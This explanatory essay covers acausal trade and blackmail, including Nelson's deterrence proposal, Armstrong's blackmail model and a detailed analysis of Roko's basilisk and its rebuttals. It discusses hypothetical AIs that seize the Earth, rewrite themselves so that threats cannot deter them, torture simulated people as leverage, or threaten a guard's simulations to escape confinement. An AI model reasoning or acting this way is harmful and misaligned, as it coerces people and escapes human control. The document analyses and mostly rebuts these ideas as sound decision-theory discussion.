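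Let *q* be the chance that the other agent predicts you correctly and responds in kind. It gives with probability *q* if you give, and with probability 1 − *q* if you keep. Then:

- giving is worth 3*q*
- keeping is worth 1 + 3(1 − *q*)

If the other agent is certain to exist, giving is better when *q* is above 2/3. If it exists with probability *e*, giving is worth 3*eq* and keeping is worth 1 + 3*e*(1 − *q*).

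| Chance that the other agent exists | Chance that it predicts you correctly | Value of giving | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2.70 | 1.30 |
| 100% | 60% | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.54 | 1.06 |

When *q* is 0.9, giving is better if *e* is above about 0.42. The threshold is much lower for larger favors. If each agent could give up 1 unit to make 100 for the other, giving would be better whenever *e* was above 0.0125.

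A causal decision theorist rejects this calculation for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. If the other agent gives with a probability *r* that doesn't depend on your choice, giving is worth 3*r* and keeping is worth 1 + 3*r*, so keeping is always worth 1 more.

An evidential decision theorist accepts the calculation as it stands. Someone who follows TDT or UDT accepts it if the other agent's choice depends on a prediction of their own choice. If the other agent would give 90% of the time whatever you did, you should keep your unit, because you would average 3.7 instead of 2.7.

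### Cheating, and caring about strangers

A trader might plan to give and then back out at the last moment. According to LessWrong's entry, a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted this too. Backing out is part of the trader's policy, so a partner who foresees it will not give. The trader also can't wait for the other side to deliver before cheating, because it never sees the other side deliver. But this argument depends on how accurate the prediction is. In the example above, cheating is the better choice whenever *q* is below 2/3.

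People also ask why an agent would care about anything in a universe it can never reach. The entry points out that we already care about things we cannot affect, such as the suffering of people who died long ago. A report that someone has destroyed an ancient artifact can upset us even if other reports say the artifact never existed. These examples show that an agent can have such preferences, but not that any particular agent does, and an agent that cares only about its own universe has nothing to gain from the trade.

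Even if both agents care, neither will cooperate if one is foolish enough to defect and the other is clever enough to foresee it. As in ordinary trade, the weaker agent must also be able to do something the stronger one finds worthwhile.

### Rolf Nelson's deterrence proposal

In 2007 Rolf Nelson made an early proposal of this kind on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He suggested how people might deter a hostile AI they had no power over. In his example, a rogue AI appears in 2040 whose only goal is to finish a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into a computer to do this, which would kill everyone.

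In 2007, Nelson suggested that people publicly promise what they would do if a friendly AI appeared instead of a rogue one. They would ask the friendly AI to simulate the rogue AI and give the simulation everything the real one would have observed. They would switch the simulation off before it finished its calculation if it tried to destroy humanity, and let it finish if it spared humanity. A real rogue AI would have read this promise on the internet and could not be sure whether it was real or simulated.

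Nelson developed the idea on his blog in late 2007, in posts including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In one draft he gave the AI a reward of 1 for seizing the world without regard for people, and 0.999 for seizing it but leaving people reasonable freedom. If *s* is the chance that the AI is in the simulation, the first option has an expected reward of 1 − *s*, because the friendly AI would shut it down there. The second earns 0.999 either way, so the AI should spare people if *s* is above 0.001. The proposal can therefore work even if the AI thinks it is probably not in a simulation, as long as sparing people lowers its reward very little.

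Nelson granted that "neither you nor I would ever accept this line of reasoning" and asked only whether an AI might. His list of possible failures included an AI that destroys the world before considering the question, and one whose goals include never letting anyone manipulate it. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he added that the simulated AI might escape, that simulating it might cost too much or break the ethical rules of the time, and that people might not bother.

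LessWrong users found further problems. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might ignore the promise, because simulated paperclips would not count as paperclips. The proposal therefore suits only goals that can be met just as well inside a simulation, such as performing a calculation. Another user objected that a rogue AI could rewrite itself, before it looked at the outside world, so that it no longer understood such threats. Anyone who simulated it would then find that they could not deter it.

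A reply to this objection compared the AI's chances under each plan. Let *P*b be its chance of finishing the calculation if it takes over the Earth, *P*g its chance if it spares us, and *P*n the chance that it is not in a simulation. If the friendly side punishes AIs that rewrite themselves to ignore threats, doing so benefits the AI only when *P*b × *P*n is greater than *P*g. With Nelson's rewards of 1 and 0.999, *P*n would have to be above 99.9%, the same as his original threshold. The objection succeeds only if the friendly side would not punish an AI for rewriting itself.

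Nelson's proposal only partly meets the conditions for an acausal threat or trade. The friendly AI and the rogue AI belong to alternative futures, so neither can affect the other, and the rogue AI acts on a prediction of what the friendly one would do. But people also send the rogue AI a message by publishing their promise. Nelson came closer to meeting the conditions in November 2007 with the Open Promise, in which people would promise to ask a future AI which promise would have been best, and then keep that one. A rogue AI would have to work out the terms for itself. Others on the mailing list went further and recast the scheme as cooperation between friendly and rogue AIs that all simulate one another, without anyone committing first.

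Nelson's acknowledged sources were philosophical. He started from Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, which he illustrated for newcomers as a "Matrix-like simulation". He also found a precedent in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. In it, Dr. Evil, who shares his name with a villain in the *Austin Powers* films, learns that someone has made a copy of him and will torture the copy unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to surrender because he might be the copy, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion.

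### Trade between possible worlds

In 2009 Nesov, who had posed counterfactual mugging, wrote on LessWrong that possible worlds can trade with each other. He described a world in which either agent A or agent B will come to exist, each with a 50% chance. Whichever agent exists can produce a small amount of what it values or a larger amount of what the other values.

Using the amounts from the earlier example, suppose each agent can produce either 1 unit for its own goal or 3 for the other's. Before the fork, the expected gain for each goal is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5 units, if each agent serves its own goal, and 0.5 × 3, or 1.5 units, if each serves the other's. An agent that thinks updatelessly will therefore serve the other's goal if it can predict that its counterpart would do the same. Nesov argued that anyone who pays in counterfactual mugging should accept this deal too. The main difference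 is that the agents, rather than Omega, have to do the predicting.

One reader objected that whatever B produces for A is useless, because it exists in a world where A doesn't. Nesov answered that A is better off whenever the things it wants happen, even in a world where it doesn't exist. He compared this with our concern for what happens after we die. Few people would accept a penny a day for life in return for the eternal torture of everyone who outlives them.

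Nesov concluded that an AI that only wants paperclips might wipe out humanity, then later restore it from surviving information and give it a small share of the universe. The AI's reason would be that people could have built a friendly AI instead, which would have set aside some resources for making paperclips if it expected the same treatment. Nesov credited part of this idea to Nelson, which documents a link between the 2007 proposal and the theory of acausal trade.

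Other readers objected that humanity would be competing with every other being that might have existed, so its share would be almost nothing. Nesov replied that the paperclip AI would trade only with AIs that had a real chance of being built. A friendly AI would qualify because people had tried to build one, and their chance of success would determine its share. A skeptic asked how anyone could calculate that chance, and why the paperclip AI should not look back further, to a time when humanity was unlikely to evolve. Nesov suggested that the paperclip AI might know too little about those earlier possibilities to trade with them.

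One participant was reminded of Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, but the species in it meet and talk. Nobody in the exchange named a story as the source of the idea.

### The baron and the countess

Agents that can predict each other can also make threats. In *The Blackmail Equation* (March 2010), LessWrong contributor Stuart Armstrong described a model that Yudkowsky had recently presented at a Singularity Institute workshop. Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and wants money to keep quiet about it. If he reveals the affair, each of them loses 100. If she pays him, she loses 10 and he gains 10.

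The baron decides after the countess, so he can choose a tactic that depends on whether she pays. He has four:

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best response | Result for baron, countess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | He reveals | He keeps quiet | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | He reveals | He reveals | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | He keeps quiet | He keeps quiet | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
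| Blackmail | He keeps quiet | He reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |

To choose a tactic, the baron has to predict the countess, who is trying to predict him. He avoids an endless regress by assuming, for each tactic he considers, that she already expects it. He then sees that only the blackmail tactic earns him anything, so he adopts it, and she pays.

Revealing the affair would hurt the baron as much as the countess, but this does not deter him from threatening it, because he is certain that the threat will work and that he will never have to carry it out. For the same reason, he could threaten to burn down his own palace or, as Armstrong suggested, "turn on an unfriendly AI". A commenter complained that the model assumes away most of the difficulty, since it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something you would much rather not do.

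Yudkowsky called the baron's position a superior epistemic vantage. The baron chooses how to respond to each thing the countess might do, while she treats his tactic as fixed. Omega has the same advantage in Newcomb's problem. It can fill the box only for one-boxers, but you can't make your choice to take one box depend on how Omega behaves. Two agents cannot both have this advantage over each other, because neither can treat the other's tactic as fixed while also making it depend on its own.

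If the baron and the countess are AIs, they exchange source code and the baron doesn't need to send a letter. In Armstrong's sketch of the countess's program, she runs the baron's program to learn his tactic if nobody has told her. In a fully acausal threat they could not exchange programs, and she would have to infer what kind of baron was likely to exist. Four months later, Roko based his argument on threats of this sort.

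### What if the countess refuses?

Readers immediately asked why the countess could not commit to never paying, the policy FDT's defenders later recommended against blackmailers. If she did, the baron would lose 100 by using the blackmail tactic and nothing by keeping quiet.

The policy is still a gamble, since some barons might blackmail her whatever they predicted. Let *b* be the fraction who would. If she always refuses, she loses 100*b* on average. If she always pays and every baron takes advantage of this, she loses 10. Refusing is better if fewer than one baron in ten would carry out the threat regardless. One commenter proposed that the countess pay only blackmailers who would have threatened even someone certain to refuse, and who had not been made that way in order to extract money. Nobody would then have an incentive to create such a blackmailer.

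The commenters disagreed about who would win if the baron and the countess both wanted to commit. One argued that whoever committed first would win, since the other would then have to respond to a commitment already made. Another replied that no agent is really first, because its program determines from the outset how it will respond. The question is harder for agents in separate universes, which have no common clock to show who committed first.

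Armstrong originally claimed that the countess could not escape by choosing her own tactics. A commenter who knew the workshop's conclusions corrected him. The workshop had found only that a baron with the superior vantage wins, and that a countess of a particular design is open to blackmail. She might gain the advantage herself, or refuse. Armstrong revised the passage and admitted in a footnote that his argument, as presented, was "a lie", because the true version would have been tedious to spell out. He also warned that his two programs might run forever against other kinds of opponent.

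Another commenter noted that the philosopher Derek Parfit had discussed some of these questions in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit considered people who always fulfill their threats and people who always ignore threats. He used "threat" to mean a declaration that you will harm both sides unless the other person complies. According to the commenter, Parfit favored ignoring threats and keeping promises in a world where everyone can see everyone else's dispositions.

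His conclusion suggests how to tell trades from threats. Both parties to a trade gain if each can predict the other, but the countess would be better off if the baron could not predict her, or if he could predict that she would never pay. An agent can therefore consistently honor trades and refuse threats, though it can be hard to tell them apart without an agreed account of what would have happened otherwise.

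### When the terms appeared

Nelson did not call his scheme acausal trade, and in 2009 Nesov spoke of possible worlds trading and of "counterfactual trade". The present terms were in use by about March 2010. A LessWrong user who had attended the workshop described themselves, in a comment on Armstrong's post, as "incredibly confused about acausal/timeless/counterfactual trade/blackmail". The alternatives suggest that people had not yet settled on a name.

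The same user had heard of rough drafts on the subject at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, but could not get hold of them. People had evidently discussed the ideas in private before anyone explained them in public, so the date of a post shows only that an idea existed by then. Even so, decision theorists were discussing both trades and threats before Roko wrote his post in July.

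EA Forum's *Acausal trade* credits the later LessWrong entry to Joshua Fox and others and dates it to 12 March 2012. Armstrong later reserved "fully" acausal trade for agents that will never interact, even after they have made their decisions. A copy of you in another universe would fit this definition, but a copy in the next room might not, because the two of you could meet after deciding.

### Cooperation across a multiverse

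Predicting an unknown agent in another universe looks almost impossible. *Counterfactual trade* (2015) acknowledges that it is hard to know how likely other worlds are, or how likely their inhabitants are to foresee ours. Caspar Oesterheld sought to rely on a general similarity in how agents think instead of detailed prediction. His *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) applied superrationality to a universe, or set of universes, large enough to contain many reasoners like us.

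Oesterheld adapts a letter that Hofstadter sent to twenty people. Each recipient can either cooperate, which adds $2 to everyone else's winnings, or defect, which earns them $5. If all twenty cooperate, each gets 19 × $2, or $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43, while a lone cooperator gets nothing. If your cooperation makes it more likely that people who think like you will cooperate too, cooperating may have the higher expected value.

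The correlation does not have to be strong. By cooperating you give up $5, while each additional cooperator among the other nineteen brings you $2. Cooperating is better if it raises each of the others' probability of cooperating by more than 5 ÷ 38, or about 13 percentage points. With a thousand others, a quarter of a percentage point would be enough. A large universe matters to the argument because many weak correlations can together outweigh what you give up by cooperating.

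In his main example, you care only about reducing suffering, and your world has very little left. You could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to you, or create a flourishing society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value those things. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art has a fascinating world with a great deal of suffering that she could relieve with little effort. If she thinks as you do, your decision to help agents like her makes it more likely that she will help agents like you.

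Oesterheld argues that you should benefit other cooperators even if they can do nothing for you, because your choice also correlates with the choices of agents who can help you. He concludes that everyone should pursue the same sum of all the cooperators' goals, weighted so that each cooperator gains equally. In practice, he recommends ordinary cooperation, moral reflection, tolerance of different values, and making sure that more capable descendants understand the argument.

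The argument works only if the other agents care about our part of the universe, we can help them, and we have some idea of what they want. Oesterheld thinks that biological and cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about their values. He also thinks that superrationality has few consequences for dealings between people on Earth, because there we usually have much better evidence than our own choices about what others will do.

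Oesterheld cites two discussions of the basic argument for superrationality that predate Hofstadter's column, by Davis in 1977 and Horgan in 1981. Oesterheld's approach is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, and the EA Forum lists an explainer and an answer to objections from February 2024.

### From trades to norms

In 2023 the researcher Andrew Critch argued for what he called acausal normalcy. He thought people had overemphasized bargains between two civilizations that simulate each other. If civilization A simulates B, B may be simulating A, which is simulating B, and so on forever. Critch proposed that the civilizations instead reason about each other with proofs, which take less computation and avoid the regress.

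He illustrated this with a result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* mean "both sides cooperate", and let □ mean "there is a proof that". Suppose the agents' programs guarantee that □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. In words, if there is a proof that provable cooperation leads to cooperation, they cooperate. Cooperation then follows:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), because if *x* is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it.
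2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because a proof of *x* together with line 1 gives a proof of □*x* → *x*.
3. □*x* → *x*, from line 2 and the guarantee.
4. □(□*x* → *x*), because lines 1 to 3 are a proof of line 3.
5. *x*, from line 4 and the guarantee.

With the lemma, neither agent has to simulate the other, and the argument ends after a few lines, so prediction takes less computation. But the lemma assumes that each agent knows how the other makes decisions, so it doesn't show how to identify a partner.

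Because a civilization doesn't know who its partners are, Critch suggested that it ask what many civilizations would approve of, rather than look for particular ones. It could then earn the goodwill of all of them at once. He thought moral philosophers had long been doing something similar. He suspected that respect for boundaries would be a common norm. For example, visitors should ask before entering your home, and aliens should ask before coming to Earth.

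On this view, acausal reasoning mostly supports familiar virtues such as honesty and nonviolence. Critch did not expect it to make AI safe, since norms do not enforce themselves and people break them constantly. One reader pointed out that a weak civilization has good reason to cooperate, but the stronger a civilization is, the less it needs anyone else's approval. A strong civilization might be restrained by uncertainty about whether something stronger exists, but there is no reason to expect this to offset its advantage exactly.

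### The dispute in 2026

LessWrong users were still arguing in 2026 about whether such trades make sense. One preferred to call them "information-based" trades. Suppose a student of history discovers that an ancient civilization wanted apples in particular places and would donate to charity in return. If its descendants might still honor the custom, leaving an apple could be a reasonable bet. All trade involves some uncertainty about whether the other side will deliver, and here there is just more of it.

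Critics replied that the example leaves out the hard part of acausal trade, which is that nobody ever sees whether you left an apple. In the example, the descendants find the apple and then donate, so the apple causes the donation. In acausal trade, if the other side will donate because it *thinks* you left an apple, you may as well keep the apple, unless what it thinks depends on what you really do. The disagreement again depends on *q* and on the dispute between causal decision theorists and their opponents.

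Another critic estimated that civilizations with that interest in apples might make up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less of all possible civilizations, and that as many might want the opposite. This is the traditional objection to Pascal's wager, that you cannot choose which god to please because rival gods would make contrary demands. According to LessWrong's entry, an agent should weight its favors by the probability that each partner exists, but equally likely opposite demands cancel out. Oesterheld and Critch avoid some of this difficulty by looking for values that many agents share, though they still need evidence of what those values are.

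The 2026 post that sparked this argument also described a case where the difficulty is much smaller. An AI system can run as many copies or near-copies, each with an excellent model of how the others decide. This removes most of the guesswork about partners and leaves the prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

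## What did Roko argue in July 2010, and does the argument work?

In the blackmail model of March 2010, the baron threatens the countess because he has worked out that she will pay. That July, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a benevolent AI might treat its own supporters the same way. His post of 23 July, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", was aimed at people who felt they ought to give everything they had to a cause. It offered them a way out of both that obligation and the AI's threat.

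### The altruist's burden

Roko had described the other part of the problem a day earlier, in "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden". Markets pay people for being useful to strangers, but charity has no such mechanism. If you give most of your income to the most effective cause, you take money and time from your friends, partner and children and spread the benefit over billions of people, who each gain a tiny amount. The people close to you notice and punish you for it, while the billions ignore you.

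Roko was thinking of people who worked to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. He wrote that someone "vitally important" in that movement was under pressure from a partner to do less, and that his own family relationships had suffered. Some readers replied that you could give about 5% of your income and still live well. Roko agreed, but said this was a trade-off between your own good and everyone else's and did not remove the conflict.

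Donors to the Singularity Institute felt this conflict acutely because they thought their money could do so much good. RationalWiki, whose editors are hostile to LessWrong, reports in its article *Roko's basilisk* that a speaker for the Institute once estimated that donations saved about 800 lives per $100. Anyone who believed a figure like that in 2010 would have found it hard to justify ordinary purchases such as a sofa. Anna Salamon of the Institute said in 2014 that her estimate had fallen since 2009 and that she would not call any particular calculation robust.

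### A benevolent AI that punishes its supporters

The AI in Roko's argument is the one these donors hoped to create. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He meant the proposal to allow for moral progress, since people today are unsure what they want and may be wrong about it. He later called it "obsolete as of 2004", but people were still discussing it as a plan in 2010.

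Roko asked what such an AI would do if it also reasoned acausally. About 150,000 people die every day, so if the AI could prevent those deaths, about 55 million people would die for each year it was delayed. It would therefore have a strong reason to want people in the past to hurry. Roko warned that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but did not give 100% of their disposable income to reducing them.

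The future would then be pleasant for everyone who had ignored the problem and "a living hell" for many of those who had worked on it, perhaps the less generous half. Roko called this "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

Roko wrote that someone at the Singularity Institute had already had terrible nightmares about this. Roko's former roommate, who had been visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, later said that the post drew on "garbled versions" of the roommate's own work there. Roko's immediate sources were therefore CEV, timeless decision theory and conversations with other researchers.

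### The lottery ticket

Roko's way out relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. As *Roko's basilisk* describes the scheme, you buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to donating any winnings to AI research. Some version of you will win and donate a fortune, which fulfills your side of the bargain with the future AI, and in nearly every branch you still have your income and your friends. The post also proposed trades with unfriendly AIs in other branches. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing all this, he answered "sure".

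The trick doesn't create any money. Suppose a $1 ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning $50 million. You will then donate $50 million in one hundred-millionth of the branches, weighted by probability. That averages 50 cents per branch, when you could have donated the whole dollar in every branch. An AI that had adopted its threat in order to raise money would have no reason to accept a substitute that raises so little, especially when it had demanded everything you could spare.

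### The argument in five steps

Without the lottery ticket, the argument runs as follows:

1. A benevolent AI would want to exist sooner, because people suffer and die while they wait for it.
2. It could adopt a policy of punishing people who foresaw it but gave too little.
3. Some people alive today can predict that policy.
4. Their prediction leads them to give more than they otherwise would.
5. The good done by the extra giving outweighs the harm done by the punishments, so the AI adopts the policy.

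Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI like this. One commenter objected that threats of torture would produce a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" at the Institute's gates instead of more donations. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and wanted to replace CEV with a design that could not punish people who were trying to reduce existential risk.

Most retellings reverse this and have Roko argue that the AI will torture you unless you help to build it, and therefore that you should help. *Roko's basilisk* introduces the argument as a reason to fund AI research, although it says further down that Roko wanted to expose a possible flaw in CEV. Both versions claim that this AI, if built, will punish people who didn't help, but Roko treated that as a reason not to build it.

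### Why Roko thought readers were at greater risk

A threat can only influence people who know about it. Let *m* be the amount by which the AI's policy raises the chance that a particular person gives, and *n* the chance that they still give too little. If *G* is the good their gift would do and *C* is the harm done by punishing them, the policy is worth applying to that person when *m* × *G* is greater than *n* × *C*.

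If the policy raises someone's chance of giving from 20% to 30%, then *m* is 0.1 and *n* is 0.7, so the gift would have to do more than seven times as much good as the punishment does harm. For someone who has never thought about future AIs, *m* is zero and punishing them would be pointless.

Roko thought that people who had considered the argument were better able to simulate the AI's reasoning, so its policy could influence them more. He wrote that if they gave extra money to escape punishment, the AI would be "even more likely to want to punish you", because they had shown that the threat worked on them. Some commenters complained that he had put them in danger by letting them read the post. Others wrote refutations, and most LessWrong users who discussed the argument rejected it.

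The values Roko's readers would have put into the formula favored the threat. When someone suggested that even one in a billion was too high a probability for his AI, Roko replied that "10^50 lives are at stake", according to *Roko's basilisk*. One billionth of that is still 10⁴¹ lives. If *G* is anywhere near that large, a critic has to show that *m* is zero or negative, or that this is the wrong way to calculate. Showing that punishing people takes a lot of resources or is unlikely to work isn't enough.

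### Does the punishment come too late?

Most people's first objection is that once the AI exists, punishing people for their past behavior would use up resources and could not make the AI exist any sooner.

Whether Roko's argument works depends on the AI's decision theory. Suppose Alice lives today and has the complete program of Bob, an AI that somebody will certainly build after she dies. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she hates if she doesn't. She can read this in his program, so she has a reason to pay even though he has never sent her a message.

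If Bob follows CDT, he has no reason to hurt Alice. By the time he runs, she has either left the money or not, and hurting her would not change that. She can foresee this, so the threat gives her no reason to leave the money. Bob would reach the same conclusion under EDT if he already knew what she had left him.

If Bob follows UDT, he chooses the policy that looked best before he knew whether Alice had paid. Her choice depends on what she reads in his program, so a policy of harming people who don't pay may have been the most profitable one. If so, he would carry it out even though it had failed with Alice, just as an updateless agent pays Omega after the coin has come up tails. Roko used TDT, which supports his argument less strongly. TDT had no settled answer to counterfactual mugging, and Bob's situation is similar because he already knows that Alice didn't pay.

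In a Reddit comment in August 2014, Yudkowsky accepted that this objection depends on CDT. He pointed out that if you formalize blackmail the same way as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, most arguments against mutual defection also count against the most obvious reason for dismissing the basilisk. People who accept UDT therefore need another objection.

### Nobody has the AI's program

Alice could predict Bob because she had his program, but nobody has the program of a future superintelligence, and nobody could work through it in their head if they did. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they deliberately tried. *Roko's basilisk* compares the task to an ant modelling a human being. If you try to imagine what the AI will do, your guess will be based on your own fears.

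The AI can benefit from being vengeful only if your behavior depends on its real policy. If you would be just as frightened of a forgiving AI as of a vengeful one, *m* is zero however frightened you are, and the AI gains nothing by it.

A defender of the argument could reply that the prediction needn't be very good. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better if the predictor is right just over 50.05% of the time, and the stakes here are much larger. Perhaps people can guess a little about how any intelligent agent would treat its supporters. But when the connection between their guesses and the AI's behavior is so weak, we can't be confident that *m* is even positive. The commenter who foresaw a mob with pitchforks suggested that it is negative, because people who expect an AI to torture them will try to prevent it from existing.

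Roko's own reaction supports that commenter's point, because he took the threat seriously and responded by opposing CEV. If people who understand the policy mostly react as he did, the policy delays the AI, and a benevolent AI that wants to exist sooner has a reason not to adopt it. Roko's conclusion therefore weakens his fourth premise.

The AI would also need to know about the donors. If it arrived centuries from now, it would have to reconstruct dead people from whatever evidence remained, and *Roko's basilisk* objects that most of the necessary information would be permanently lost. This objection is weaker against an AI that arrives within a few decades. Many of the people involved would still be alive, and the AI could learn from bank records and old forum posts who knew about it and what they gave.

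### Bluffing and refusing

Even an AI that could influence people in the past would do best if they believed its threat of punishment and it never had to carry it out. Yudkowsky compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would most like to defect while the other trusts them and cooperates. For the AI, defecting means letting everyone believe the threat and then torturing nobody. A benevolent AI would have another reason not to torture anyone, because it would count torture as a serious harm.

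Alice could rule out a bluff by reading Bob's program. People who can't read an AI's program have no way to tell a vengeful AI from one that only seems vengeful, so this objection depends on the same gap in their knowledge. Two AIs that understood each other thoroughly might close the gap, and Yudkowsky thought they might do so to cooperate. He asked why anyone would make that effort just to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

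People can also refuse to respond. In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote that there was "an obvious equilibrium" in which you accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. If an AI can predict that you will give nothing in response to a threat, *m* is zero and threatening you wastes effort. If it can't predict this, it doesn't understand you well enough for an acausal threat to work.

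A person can refuse unfair demands some of the time without rejecting every one. In a later comment about a different problem, Yudkowsky discussed the ultimatum game, in which two people get nothing unless they agree how to divide some money. If there is $10 and you think $5 each is fair, but the other player insists on $6, you agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player can then expect slightly less than $5 (5/6 × $6), which is less than they would get by asking for a fair share.

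The countess's difficulty remains, since some blackmailers may carry out their threats whatever they predict. Nobody has yet proved that agents following TDT or UDT would ignore blackmail in general, or shown that they would give in. Yudkowsky acknowledged the lack of a proof in 2010, when he said that "until we have a better worked-out version of TDT" in which to prove the equilibrium, it should be obvious. If such agents turned out to be easy to blackmail, that would be a reason to look for a better decision theory.

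Human beings have an easier way out, because they don't have to follow any decision theory. *Roko's basilisk* advises anxious readers that if a theory gives terrible results, they can stop using it. This is reasonable advice for them, but it doesn't help someone choosing which theory to build into a machine.

### Would a benevolent AI do this?

Yudkowsky also denied that an AI that tortured its supporters could count as friendly. Torture and blackmail conflict with ordinary human values, which CEV was supposed to preserve. He put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it at "~0", and said that if he had expected a particular design to do this, he would have built something else. Roko also wanted a different design, but the two disagreed about whether CEV would lead to torture.

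Roko had some reason to suspect that it might. In 2007 Yudkowsky had said he would choose to have one person tortured for 50 years if that were the only way to keep dust specks out of the eyes of an enormous number of people. An AI that shared this view would not rule out torture on principle. But in Yudkowsky's example the torture is certain to prevent the specks. Roko's AI would torture people after the benefit had either arrived or failed to arrive, so its calculation only works if people had accurately predicted what it would do. CEV would also depend on what humanity wanted on reflection, and people might well reject a future that relied on torturing those who had tried to bring it about.

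The novelist Charles Stross objected that people today would have only a very indirect role in creating a superintelligence that had repeatedly redesigned itself. He compared punishing them to punishing "Hitler's great-great-grandmother" for failing to foresee her descendant. As an argument about blame, this misses Roko's point, because his AI punishes people to influence them, whether or not they deserve it. The objection is stronger as a point about *G*. If one person's donation hardly affects when the AI arrives, the AI gains little by threatening that person.

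### Is a copy of you really you?

If you die before the AI exists, it can only punish a simulation of you. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) summarizes the threat by saying that the AI will "clone you and torture your clone". Yudkowsky holds that a sufficiently exact copy of you is you, since neither has a better claim to be the original. Someone who agrees has a selfish reason to fear what happens to the copy.

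Rejecting this view of identity makes the threat weaker for most people, but doesn't remove it. *Roko's basilisk* claims that the argument then becomes meaningless, because you won't feel the copy's pain. But the AI might arrive while you are still alive. You might also care about the copy as you would about any other person, and Roko's readers were people who gave money to help strangers.

In another version of the threat, you can't be sure that you aren't already the copy. Armstrong had described something like this in February 2010, when he imagined an AI that tries to talk its way out of confinement by threatening to torture simulations of its guard. Roko didn't use this version. The same reasoning can also be used against the AI, which can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation itself. Someone more powerful may be watching to see whether it tortures people, as in Nelson's plan for deterring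 a rogue AI.

### Rival AIs and Pascal's wager

*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* calls the argument "a sort of a transhumanist Pascal's Wager". The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that you should live as a believer even if you doubt that God exists, because what you give up is finite and the possible reward or punishment is infinite. The traditional reply is that a rival god might punish you for doing so.

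Yudkowsky made the same reply in the original discussion, noting that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite demands. Let *d* be the chance of an AI that punishes people who give too little, minus the chance of one that punishes people who give. If being punished is as bad for you as losing *H* dollars, giving away *c* dollars is worthwhile when *d* × *H* is greater than *c*. If the two kinds of AI are equally likely, *d* is zero and no punishment is severe enough to make giving worthwhile. In 2020 Roko compared his argument to Pascal's wager and said it failed for this reason.

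The two chances may not be exactly equal, because in 2010 people were trying to build a benevolent AI and nobody was trying to build one that would torture its own donors. If *H* is enormous, even a tiny difference between the chances could matter. A critic then has to argue that tiny probabilities of huge outcomes should not determine what you do, a problem LessWrong writers call Pascal's mugging.

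In December 2010 Roko put the chance of serious harm to himself from these ideas at "more like 1/500", which he didn't consider minute. That would be about right if the argument needed nine independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, since 0.5⁹ is 1/512. The figure would be much lower if several of those assumptions were far less likely. An obvious candidate is the assumption that a human being can usefully predict a superintelligence.

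The comparison with Pascal's wager also has limits. Pascal asked for a pious life, while Roko's AI wants all your spare money and offers only to leave you alone in return. People can decline to build an AI, as Roko wanted them to, but Pascal's gambler can't prevent God from existing. Roko's AI also has a motive to punish only people who predicted it, whereas Pascal's God punishes unbelievers whether or not they have heard of the wager.

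The objections fare differently under the different decision theories:

| Objection | If the AI follows CDT | If the AI follows TDT or UDT |
|---|---|---|
| The punishment comes too late | Holds | Fails if people can predict the AI accurately |
| Nobody knows the AI well enough | Holds, but isn't needed | Holds |
| The AI would rather bluff | Holds | Holds unless people can detect the bluff |
| People can ignore threats | Holds, but isn't needed | Holds if the AI can predict this, though there is no general proof |
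| Rival AIs might demand the opposite | Holds | Holds to the extent that they are equally likely |

Whether a benevolent AI would torture anyone depends on its values, and whether a copy is you depends on your view of personal identity. Neither answer depends on the choice of decision theory.

### What did Yudkowsky believe?

Yudkowsky replied soon after Roko's post appeared. He called Roko an idiot and wrote, in capital letters, that people should not think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only that could give the superintelligences a motive to carry out their threats. He banned the post, saying he wanted both to prevent nightmares and to avoid giving any distant superintelligence such a motive. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking in that much detail knew enough to do it, and was not sure that he did himself.

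Many readers took this to mean that Yudkowsky believed Roko's argument, but in 2014 he said that he never had. He said it had been obvious to him that no AI based on CEV would punish people in this way, and he had treated that part of the post as a distraction. He was worried that one of a large class of similar ideas might survive the objections. Since none of these ideas could benefit readers, he saw no reason to publish them even if they were probably harmless. He had been shocked that Roko posted the idea despite thinking the danger might be real.

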